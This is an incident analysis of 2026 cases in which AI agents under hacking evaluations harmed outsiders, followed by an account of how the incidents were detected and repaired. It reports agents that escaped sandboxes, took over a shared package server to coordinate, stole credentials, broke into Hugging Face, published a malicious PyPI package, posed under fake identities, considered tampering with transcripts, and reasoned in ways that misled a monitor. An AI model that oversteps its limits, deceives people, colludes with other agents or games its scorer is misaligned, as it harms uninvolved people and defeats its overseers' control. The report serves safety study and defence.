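Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October, the same day as AISI. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Neither organisation considered the missing instructions a sufficient excuse.

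XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two organisations agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the tests.

In September, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran the model through simulated hacking challenges. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (Järviniemi et al., 2026) reports that the model, the newest from OpenAI that AISI tested, tried to deliver harmful code to an uninvolved outsider in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

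Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of the simulated runs the model wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet.

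## Task designs, tool grants and scoring rules that invited the harm

The agents that harmed outsiders in 2026 were taking three kinds of test. OpenAI ran ExploitGym in its own sandbox. Irregular ran capture-the-flag exercises on machines left connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI ran practice networks and deliberately allowed internet access. The table compares the conditions. The Claude column covers all seven runs, including the one from January.

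| Condition | OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | Claude in Irregular's tests | OpenAI's and Meta's models in Irregular's tests | AISI's practice networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task? | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Two runs lost their target; unclear for the rest | Not published | Apparently, but a faulty prompt made some runs look unsolvable |
| Internet access, as stated | Prompt not published | None | None for OpenAI's model; not published for Meta's | Allowed, with no rules for its use |
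| Internet access, in fact | Only through a package server, which agents exploited | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Stated scope | Only the named flaw | No list of permitted systems | Not published | Some networks permitted, others excluded |
| Shared services | A package server | None reported | None reported | Public sites such as GitHub |
| Budget | Varied; many runs lasted days | About 10 to 34 hours of work per run | Not published | Not published; one attack lasted about 34 hours |
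| Number of agents | Tens of thousands, of which about 700 attacked Hugging Face | One in each of seven runs | Not published | 122 runs, ten with unsanctioned actions |
| Scorer | Checked only the flag | Flag; other checks not published | Not published | Flag; other checks not published |
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off | Not published | Off |
| Worst outcome | Break-in at Hugging Face and use of accounts elsewhere | Data taken and an account deleted at one company, a harmful package on PyPI, break-ins at other organisations | A real website entered; a company's internal systems reportedly changed | Harmful code offered to a stranger's project and rejected |

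Internet access is the only condition common to every column, almost by definition, since an agent with no connection can't reach an outsider. Most of the agents were also stuck, but Mythos 5 was an exception, as it settled on its PyPI attack after fewer than 70 actions.

### Which cases count as reward hacking

Nothing published suggests that any owners of the affected systems had agreed to take part. Whether a case counts as reward hacking that harmed outsiders therefore depends mainly on the agent's motive and on whether it used a method the task's designers did not intend.

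| Case | Acted for the score? | Left the intended route? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, against an explicit rule |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Yes | Probably |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Yes | Unclear at first, then yes |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Yes | Probably |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | Probably | Unclear |
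| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Yes | Yes, if obvious limits count |

In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, although in some cases a model had tried to stop. This is good evidence of motive in the four Claude cases from Irregular's tests. The intended route is harder to establish because the prompts did not list the permitted systems.

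Irregular may have intended Mythos 5 to solve the exercise by publishing a package. But the model later used a security company's leaked credentials to get into that company's database. The exercise's designers can't have planned that, because the company became involved only by scanning the package. Anthropic's internal research model mistook the machines it was attacking for other contestants' machines. Even if they had been, taking another contestant's flag would have been a strange way to pass its own test.

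Meta has published too little about the Muse Spark 1.1 case to establish whether it was reward hacking. The case involved an intrusion during an evaluation, but Meta has not described the task or the model's reasoning.

### Tasks that nobody has solved

Each of the 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as a solved one. Part of this gap probably arises because an agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, while a stuck agent keeps running and has more time to find the board and post on it. The figure is strong evidence that mainly stuck agents used the board, but weaker evidence that being stuck made any given agent 47 times as likely to misbehave.

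Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may just be very hard, and a better model could solve them. But the benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit through the named flaw. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, and its 700 solved tasks may include some that models passed through a different flaw. When ExploitGym's makers checked GPT-5.5's work, they accepted only 120 of its 210 flags.

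At least one task looks impossible. The agent that started the main message board had instructions to use a flaw whose output the program threw away. METR reports that, after hours of work, the agent concluded that the flaw could never reveal the flag.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures cheating on ordinary programming tasks with tests altered to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail these tests, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. Leading models cheated often, for example by editing the tests. They generally cheated less when the researchers hid the tests, wrote stricter instructions or let them stop and ask for a human.

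The method can't measure how much of the cheating happened because the tasks were impossible, since a model might pass a solvable task honestly. It also involves no outsiders who could be harmed. But it does show that changing a task's design can change how often the same model cheats.

One remedy is to remove impossible tasks, and AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Such checks are feasible for a practice network, because its designers can solve it themselves, but much harder for ExploitGym, where many tasks have no worked solution. Dropping all 198 unsolved tasks would also remove the hardest solvable ones, which are the most useful for measuring the best models.

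Allowing the model to quit would be less burdensome. Anthropic's internal research model quit a broken task within four turns when the prompt allowed it to without penalty. The exit has to work, though. The early version of Opus 4.6 had a command for ending its task, but the command failed. If the test is used in training, a justified exit also has to earn some reward, or the model will learn not to quit.

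### Longer budgets

OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning tokens were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. Its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task.

More time would raise these rates even if the agents' behaviour never changed. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of leaving its task in any given hour. Over two hours, the total chance is about 2%. Over 48 hours it is:

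1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 38%

OpenAI's account suggests that the hourly chance also rises, since its agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on. OpenAI has not published figures that would separate the two effects.

The agent behind the main message board experimented for about seven hours before it posted a request for help. ExploitGym's original two-hour limit would have stopped it long before that. Another agent might still have started a board, and a different group had already done so that afternoon.

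In Anthropic's timelines, Opus 4.7 found the real company after more than 1,800 actions, and Mythos 5 published its package after about 1,400. Anthropic's internal research model began breaking into neighbouring machines at around action 770. A limit of 700 actions would have ended all three runs before the worst damage, although Mythos 5 had by then tried to use credentials for online payment services.

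Such a limit has a real drawback. Opus 4.7 spent its first 1,800 actions on its proper target, and a tester needs runs of that length to learn what a patient attacker could achieve. Long runs are defensible, but the isolation has to hold for longer too, and a sandbox that is adequate for a two-hour test may not be adequate for a four-day one.

### Shared tools

According to METR, the ExploitGym tasks tended to lead agents to the package server, where they noticed traces of other agents at work. The tasks had this effect because an agent trying to exploit a flaw in existing software has reason to look for other versions of that software or for someone else's attack on it.

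The agents could leave messages using only their permissions for installing packages, so OpenAI could not have prevented the July board merely by guarding its administrator accounts. Running several copies of the same task made cooperation even more attractive, and some agents with identical tasks formed teams.

Agents could do harm without working together. Each of the four Claude models in Irregular's tests worked alone, and all four got into outside systems. At OpenAI, the shared server mainly made the attack larger, because hundreds of agents could use a method that one of them had found.

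Giving each run its own package server would remove the shared message board. It might not end the communication, because METR found that agents had also exchanged messages in other parts of the server, on outside services and through Hugging Face datasets. These carried only a small share of the traffic in July, perhaps because the main board was convenient. AISI's agents communicated through public messages on GitHub. Separate servers therefore work best if the agents also can't post anywhere on the internet.

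### Missing rules and false statements

A written rule did not guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI's agents had a clear instruction to use only the named flaw, and hundreds of them ignored it. But that instruction only restricted their method, and it threatened to fail runs that broke it. Many agents treated it as a fact about the scoring and tried to get round the scoring. A ban on touching any system outside the test would have addressed the break-in directly.

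AISI's prompt specified which networks were off limits but left out the internet. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the institute listed five possible contributing factors in its technical report, where it also acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

In the experiments with edited transcripts, explicit bans stopped Opus 4.7 every time but Mythos 5 only most of the time, so wording alone isn't a reliable safeguard. It is still an easy precaution. One sentence can permit attacks on the listed machines and forbid them everywhere else without making the intended hacking any harder.

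A false statement in the prompt is a different kind of fault, because it gives the agent a reason to misread what it finds. Every Claude prompt in Irregular's tests stated that there was no internet access. Two models took the real internet for a simulation, while Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real. Anthropic found that in 87% of its reasoning steps, the early version of Opus 4.6 described the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise.

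The statement probably made several mistakes easier, but it did not push the models into any particular one. If a model believed the statement, it had no reason to expect a stranger's computer. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 also attacked an outsider even though the internet access was no secret, so a true statement might not have been enough to restrain that model.

Testers can easily check a claim that the test machine has no outside access. Before each run, a script on the machine could try to reach a harmless outside address and cancel the run if it got through. The prompt could also tell the agent what to do if it finds an unexpected connection, so that stopping to report it counts as following instructions.

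### Scorers that are hidden or see only the result

OpenAI's agents knew that they had to use the named flaw, but they didn't know how anyone would check that they had, and they guessed wrong. Willison dates the ExploitGym paper to 11 May, so a detailed description of the scoring had been public for about two months when the July tests began. OpenAI's version of the scoring left out the stage that worried the agents most.

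METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser criteria, which included some other ways of interfering with the scorer, gave estimates of around 50%. OpenAI's research on reward-seeking is relevant because, if more reinforcement learning makes a model defer more to what it believes its grader wants, a wrong belief about the grader can do more harm in a heavily trained model.

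Telling the agents truthfully how they were scored would have solved only part of the problem. If they had known that OpenAI checked only the flag, most could have submitted the one they had derived and finished. They would probably have left Hugging Face alone, but OpenAI's scores would have been worthless. If OpenAI had run the stricter check and described it accurately, the scores would have been better, but the stuck agents would still have had an incentive to fool the check.

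A more basic fault was that agents could, and did, work out the flags from public information and a default setting that OpenAI had apparently left unchanged. A private random value would have prevented this. But that change alone might have made the agents more likely to look for real solutions on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would also have needed to deal with the impossible tasks.

Scorers that check only the result can reward cheating, and in OpenAI's training one such scorer rewarded an agent for a copied software library. Reading the transcript as well would catch many such cases. But AISI's study of cheating found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their chain of thought. A scorer that reads transcripts should therefore judge mainly what the agent did, using a record that the agent can't alter.

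### The effect of a production prompt

OpenAI gives research models under test short, generic system prompts (standing instructions placed before the task). When models instead worked on ExploitGym with the system prompt and harness of a released product, OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold, the largest reported effect of any design change.

OpenAI calls the product ChatGPT in one place and Codex, its coding agent, in another. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, so it is partly a general statement of scope.

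The company calls these experiments preliminary, and its statement that the rate "can drop" this far suggests a best case more than an average. It changed the prompt and the harness together, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. It also published the ratio without the underlying rates. If 10% of agents attacked infrastructure in the research set-up, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 0.1%, or 20 attackers instead of 2,000 in a test with 20,000 agents.

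Twenty might be enough, since in July a single agent's discovery brought in hundreds of others. But those others would have had the same prompt, and most would presumably have been less willing to join.

It is also unclear whether the production set-up lowers the score. Testers use light prompts because they want to see everything a model can do, and a model that is cautious about everything would look less capable than it is. If the production set-up left the score on the permitted target unchanged, there would be little reason to keep testing without its prompt. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the ExploitGym scores from both set-ups.

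### Design or disposition

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the incidents involving its own models reflect a failure of operational security and also two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Anthropic doesn't accept that the testers alone were at fault and the models merely did what the conditions encouraged.

The best evidence that models behave differently comes from AISI's test, which put seven of them in the same set-up. Five took no unsanctioned actions, while Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs. In its broader study of cheating, the institute attributed such differences largely to how each developer trains its models.

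Anthropic controlled the conditions even more tightly by placing different models at the same points in the incident transcripts and sampling one turn. The table gives the approximate share of samples in which each model held back.

| Model | Before committing to the PyPI attack | Before attacking neighbouring machines | On finding the real company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% | Under half |
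| Opus 4.8 | 80% | About a quarter | Just under half |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | Just under half |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

The models differ, since Mythos 5.1 held back most of the time in all three situations and Mythos 5 did so in none. But Opus 5 held back every time in one situation and almost never in another. A model's willingness to attack strangers seems to depend on the situation, so a tester couldn't rely on a single measurement of it.

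An incident requires both an accidental way out and a model that misuses it, so the two rates multiply. If one run in 100 contains a way out and the model misuses it in 20% of those runs, there will be an average of one incident in every 500 runs. If the model misuses it in only 2% of those runs, the rate falls to one in 5,000. Closing every way out would reduce the rate to zero, but a tester can't be sure they have closed them all, especially when the model under test is good at finding flaws that nobody knew about.

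Design faults therefore explain how an agent could reach someone outside the evaluation and why its task pushed it to look for such a person. They are a much weaker explanation for why Mythos 5 kept deceiving people after someone had called its code malware, or why agents carried on when they knew Hugging Face was out of scope.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which would be 1% to 4% if the company launched 20,000 to 70,000 of them. Anthropic's July figure was six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Ranking the three on these numbers would be quite wrong.

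The rate of bad runs depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic picked its 141,000 transcripts because it thought the model could have reached the internet in them. It later searched about 481 million, including many from training unrelated to hacking. Seven bad runs in that larger set come to about 1 in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of thousands between July and September, but this doesn't mean Anthropic's models became that much safer, because the two sets contained different kinds of runs.

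The agents also had different opportunities. AISI gave every agent a working connection, whereas OpenAI's agents first had to break the package server, so their rate partly measures skill. A days-long run offers far more chances to go wrong than an hour-long one, and none of the three rates adjusts for run length.

The runs were also not independent. OpenAI's 700 attackers took part in one campaign and shared their methods, so they are closer to one very large incident than to 700 small ones. At AISI, later agents found and used what an earlier agent had left on GitHub. A laboratory that searches its records more thoroughly will also find more incidents, and so will appear worse than one that barely searches.

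Running the same models through the same simulated test avoids most of these problems, but the result still depends heavily on the test. AISI and Anthropic each ran such a test on the same four Claude models.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code, AISI's simulation | Did severe harm, Anthropic's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

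Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the other models in both tests, but for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 the two tests' rates differ by a factor of 30 or more. This is partly because Anthropic also counted faked identities, deception and break-ins, while AISI counted only attempts to deliver harmful code to an uninvolved outsider.

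## How the incidents were detected

None of the testers stopped their agents before the agents had acted against an outsider. AISI found out after about three days and OpenAI after 11 days. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest case.

| Incident | First known action against an outsider | When the tester found out | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving a test machine |
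| Hugging Face attack | 9 July | 20 July | Stolen credentials that turned up after an alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Three Claude incidents in Irregular's tests | April | 24 July | A search of old transcripts |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Collecting transcripts for METR |

The count for OpenAI starts with the takeover of the Modal customer's container, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The table leaves out the OpenAI and Meta models that broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July, and Meta has not said how it learned of its case.

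### OpenAI's alerts

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The next warning came on 27 June, the day after agents took over the package server. According to OpenAI, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network will accept a connection.

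The staff on call traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Even so, they advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. An alert traced to a hacking test may have seemed harmless because scanning is normal in such tests, but the staff also knew that agents meant to work alone were exchanging messages.

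The alert on 5 July came after the agents had overloaded the server. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that an intruder had gained administrator control. OpenAI replaced the server and, according to Axios, believed it had fixed the problem.

At that point, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information had apparently not reached them. That may have affected the repair, which dealt with the flaw in the server but left the agents' tendency to cooperate in place. The agents had a new board running the day after the hacking tests resumed.

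OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, although the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in the meantime. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect directly to the internet. The agent wasn't permitted internet access, so it had no good reason to try this, but OpenAI doesn't mention the block triggering an alert.

The alert at 12:03 on 19 July was about unusual requests from accounts linked to the package server. OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Much of the worst damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in between. The agents read the company's stored passwords and keys at 14:43 and took full control of a host machine at 15:59.

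While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and it contacted the company on 20 July. Four days earlier, Hugging Face had published a notice describing an autonomous system that worked from many short-lived sandboxes and seemed to be built on security-research software. In hindsight, the description clearly resembles the large hacking test OpenAI was running in sandboxes at the time, but it would also have fitted a criminal using similar software, and OpenAI thought it had closed its agents' way out.

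All three June and July alerts fell on a weekend. OpenAI does not say whether this affected its response. It accepts that some early signals could have led it to act sooner, and it is still reviewing how it handled them. There is little outside evidence about OpenAI's response, because METR did not examine its investigation process.

### What the affected organisations noticed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It uses a language model to separate real threats from noise in its security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. The company doesn't say when the first of them appeared. The agents got in early on a Saturday, and Hugging Face locked them out on the Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts used to take longer.

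Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack. It first sent its logs to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a company investigating a break-in from the intruder. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished the reconstruction in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

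On 27 July, Anthropic tried to notify three of the organisations that Claude had attacked. It had reached two by the time it published its first account, and neither had noticed anything.

PyPI automatically removed Mythos 5's harmful package, but Anthropic did not learn of the incident until it searched its own records. A tester that waited for complaints would therefore have missed all three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

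### The alarm at AISI

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the harmful code change on GitHub. AISI then stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

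This response was far quicker than OpenAI's on 27 June, partly because the team read what the agent was doing and treated it as an emergency. The alert had revealed only some odd traffic, which didn't show that the agent had invented identities or was trying to deceive a maintainer.

The alert also came late, because the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. AISI acknowledges that it relied on general security monitoring, which detected the traffic afterwards, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

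At least one outsider publicly warned about malware before AISI ended the test. In the timeline that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, the agent replies to this warning, so it must still have been running.

The network alarm pointed to one machine. After containing the incident, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them.

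### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic found all of its incidents in stored transcripts, and it began looking for them only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It started the search and stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, and had identified three incidents by 24 July.

Before then, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live. In general, though, Anthropic ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests had finished. A sample is a poor way to find something this rare. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its samples, but if it had reviewed a random 1% of transcripts, the chance of including any of the seven bad runs would have been:

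1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 7%

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. The company relied on AI agents for the search so that it could disclose quickly. The agents missed a group of transcripts from other runs with internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling records for METR.

The failure therefore came before anyone, human or AI, had read the January transcript. Restricting a search to runs with internet access requires knowing which runs had it, and the incidents had happened because Anthropic was wrong about which runs did.

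Anthropic then searched much more widely, as its September report describes. It gathered about 481 million transcripts, including everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and records from reinforcement learning. The search had two stages:

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
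2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse. This is much better evidence than the July result because Anthropic no longer had to guess in advance which tests were connected, but it still leaves several gaps.

The scan could pass on only transcripts that contained the signs it was looking for. Claude might also have misjudged some of the 9.2 million transcripts, and people could have checked only a small fraction of its decisions. Anthropic included "many" of its evaluations unrelated to hacking, which implies that it left some out. A company's search also may not cover tests that other organisations run. Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project was at least as serious as some of the four incidents, but it did not appear in the results, presumably because AISI held the transcripts.

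Finding all four known cases is a useful check on the method, but four is a small number. Suppose the search had an 80% chance of catching any given incident, independently of the others. It would still find all four this often:

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

So a search that misses one incident in five could easily have produced this result. Anthropic also designed the search after studying these incidents, which probably made them easier to find than incidents of an unfamiliar kind.

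In August, Anthropic separately ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In tests using its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

### Testing monitors on past incidents

Both companies later checked whether monitors that were not running during the tests would have caught their agents. OpenAI reports that the filters on its products would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. It also reports that auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. According to OpenAI, the system that now monitors agents' chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a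 day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The third result is the most relevant because testers can leave such a system on while they measure hacking ability. OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought before July, but mainly for agents that wrote code inside the company, not for research tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote in their reasoning that their actions were out of scope, so a monitor could have found plenty of evidence there.

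A day's warning might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, depending on how the staff responded. They had received an alert on 27 June, investigated it correctly and let the test continue. A day's warning might still have been too late for the Modal customer, whose machine the agents had entered nearly two days before the break-in.

Anthropic published more detailed results for its three July incidents. It tested its cyber classifiers and auto mode, a feature of its coding product Claude Code that checks each proposed action and refuses the dangerous ones. It also tested an offline monitor, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads transcripts after the event and a second filter checks what the model flags.

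| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Offline monitor without the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% | About 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% during the attack | Not published |
| Anthropic's internal research model | 7% | Enough to flag the incident | None |

The cyber classifiers would have blocked all three runs almost immediately because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic tested the classifiers on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet. Blocking the runs would protect outsiders, but it would also end the legitimate test, so the classifiers are not useful for monitoring this kind of evaluation.

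Auto mode would probably have prevented most of the harm from Opus 4.7, because in limited re-runs the model generally left the real company alone after being blocked. Mythos 5 often kept trying similar actions, and auto mode blocked it again. Auto mode blocked Anthropic's internal research model at a low rate, possibly because its run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

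After three refusals in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to continue. Anthropic thinks a model could hardly have carried out these attacks without the user noticing. That is reasonable for a programmer at a desk, but when a tester runs thousands of agents, there may be nobody watching any particular one.

The most worrying result is that Mythos 5's biased reasoning misled the offline monitor as well as Mythos 5 itself. The model's chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as simulated, so the monitor classified the activity as permitted. The monitor could recognise the danger in the actions themselves, since it flagged about half of them once Anthropic removed the reasoning.

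Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not be a good solution. The monitor flagged the run by Anthropic's internal research model only because the model had recognised the harm and written about it. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because it was hard to tell from the rest of the transcript that anyone had been harmed. The model recognised that the company was real only near the end of its run, so even the successful flag would presumably have come when the model was already stopping.

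A tester could check each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either check flagged it. This would probably have caught all three incidents. It would also produce more false alarms, and neither company gave false-alarm rates with its results. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000 would send about 48,000 to human reviewers.

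More false alarms can make people dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged flawed training tasks, but reviewers had sometimes marked the flags as mistakes, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic also tested the live monitors it built after the incidents, which look for sandbox escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It says they "reliably" catch the behaviour in the incident transcripts, but gives no percentages. Anthropic built the monitors with these incidents in mind, so success on them is weaker evidence than success on new incidents would be.

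### Alarms, transcripts and live blocking

Network alarms, transcript review and live blocking catch different things at different times.

| Method | What it examines | When it can act | Record in these incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alarm | Traffic, logins and requests to services | Once unusual activity has begun | Led AISI to its incident; OpenAI misjudged two of three alerts |
| Transcript review | The agent's reasoning, actions and results | After the actions, in practice hours to months later | Found all four Claude incidents |
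| Live blocking | The action an agent is about to take | Before the action | Not reported in these tests; did well in later trials |

A network alarm is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's own explanation. Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation could not have changed what AISI's security tool recorded. But hacking tests produce many scans and failed logins, so responders need some other way to decide which alerts matter. At OpenAI, a port sweep that would have been alarming on an ordinary office network came from a test in which agents were supposed to carry out attacks.

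Transcripts provide most of the missing context. They can show that an agent knew it was out of scope, or that it mistook a real person for a character in the exercise. Companies can also search them again after learning of a new kind of failure, as Anthropic did. Transcripts and monitor tests are weaker evidence when records have been altered or when models are aware of being tested.

Live blocking is the only one of these methods that can prevent the harm rather than just report it. When Anthropic's new classifier detects an attempted escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But it has to classify the action before the agent's next steps are known. A false alarm ends a legitimate run and may make the model look less capable than it is. During training, the model could also learn to evade the classifier, so Anthropic uses a modified version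 there.

A monitor also needs to be told which systems the agent may attack. Anthropic's prompts for the Irregular tests didn't list any, so a monitor given the same prompts could have detected internet access but might have struggled to judge whether a particular machine was a permitted target.

OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. On 11 July, Hugging Face's production credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after its server first disclosed them. An alert triggered by the theft could have met OpenAI's target and still arrived after the credentials had spread.

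## Repairs, responsibility and lawsuits

OpenAI's 30-minute target was one of dozens of changes that testers announced in August 2026. Some were already in place and others were planned, but the announcements don't always make clear which. For instance, OpenAI's technical report lists tools that the company "is developing" under the heading "Changes made".

### What the testers stopped and changed

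On 20 July, OpenAI began blocking ExploitGym from running. It also cut off outbound network access from its research sandboxes and later removed the package server from them. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work using the internal research model and its close relatives, but on 29 July it found another version still in light use. The weights remain in restricted storage, so the experiments METR could not run are still possible.

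OpenAI's new design puts risky code in separate virtual machines behind two network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the larger cluster of machines. If each barrier failed in one run in 100, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in one run in 10,000. But the failures would be related if both barriers let traffic through to the same weak service, like the old package server. OpenAI says it is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing such services.

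In August, the company was still developing tools to halt a whole class of evaluations at once and to end a test automatically when staff don't respond to an alert. But it reported a new rule that responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that agents were misusing the package server and still let the test run. The new rule would probably have required them to pause it.

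Anthropic had started a large security drive in April, months before it knew of any incident. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. After the July discoveries, it paused other organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

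Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and the tester should confirm this before every evaluation. Before the real test, the model should try to break out under close human supervision, and should stop and report if it succeeds. The tester should also check that each task is solvable, state the scope in the prompt, and give the same scope to a monitor that runs live during the test. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of telling the model that it has no access, because that may be false.

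These practices address almost every known fault in Irregular's tests. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it will check that its partners follow them.

AISI already had tight network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its practice networks. Its staff must also justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

| Tester | Reported as in place in August | Still promised | Had hacking tests resumed? |
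|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtual machines for risky code; no package server in research sandboxes | Fast shutdown tools; continuous automated attacks on its own defences | ExploitGym was still off, and lower-risk tests needed clearance |
| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes; live blocking; practices for outside testers | Similar practices for organisations with access to Mythos 5; a manual review of some training tasks | Yes, both its own and outside tests |
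| AISI | Internet access only when justified | Finer network controls; live monitoring; an audit of past tests | Not stated |

AISI did test GPT-6 Astra in September, but in simulations that fabricated the results of the model's actions.

### Realistic tests and safe ones

AISI argues that a real attacker would have internet access, so testing a model without it may underestimate what an attacker could do with that model. A developer relying on the result could then release the model with weak safeguards, and the public would bear the risk. Testing without internet access also makes it harder to learn how a model would treat a real stranger.

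The argument for isolation is that outsiders never agreed to take part. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had to detect an attack that AISI, a government institute, had made possible. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but a tester can often supply those in advance or from stored copies. OpenAI now limits its high-risk workloads to a cached internet service of this kind. Caching makes tests somewhat less realistic, because an agent can't fetch a tool that nobody thought to store. The cache is also another shared service that agents might attack.

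Anthropic may make exceptions for outside testers who need internet access. It will work with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This condition is sensible but demanding, since Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's own monitors.

Isolation seems the better default for measuring hacking skill, because testers can build practice websites and store the tools an attacker would probably use. It works much less well for learning how a model treats real people, but deliberately exposing strangers to an attack to learn this is hard to defend.

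### Notification and fault

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on the day it found them. Hugging Face had locked the agents out a week earlier. OpenAI also reported the flaws in its package server to JFrog, which makes the software, and helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and check the fixes. The fixes should also benefit other organisations that run the same software.

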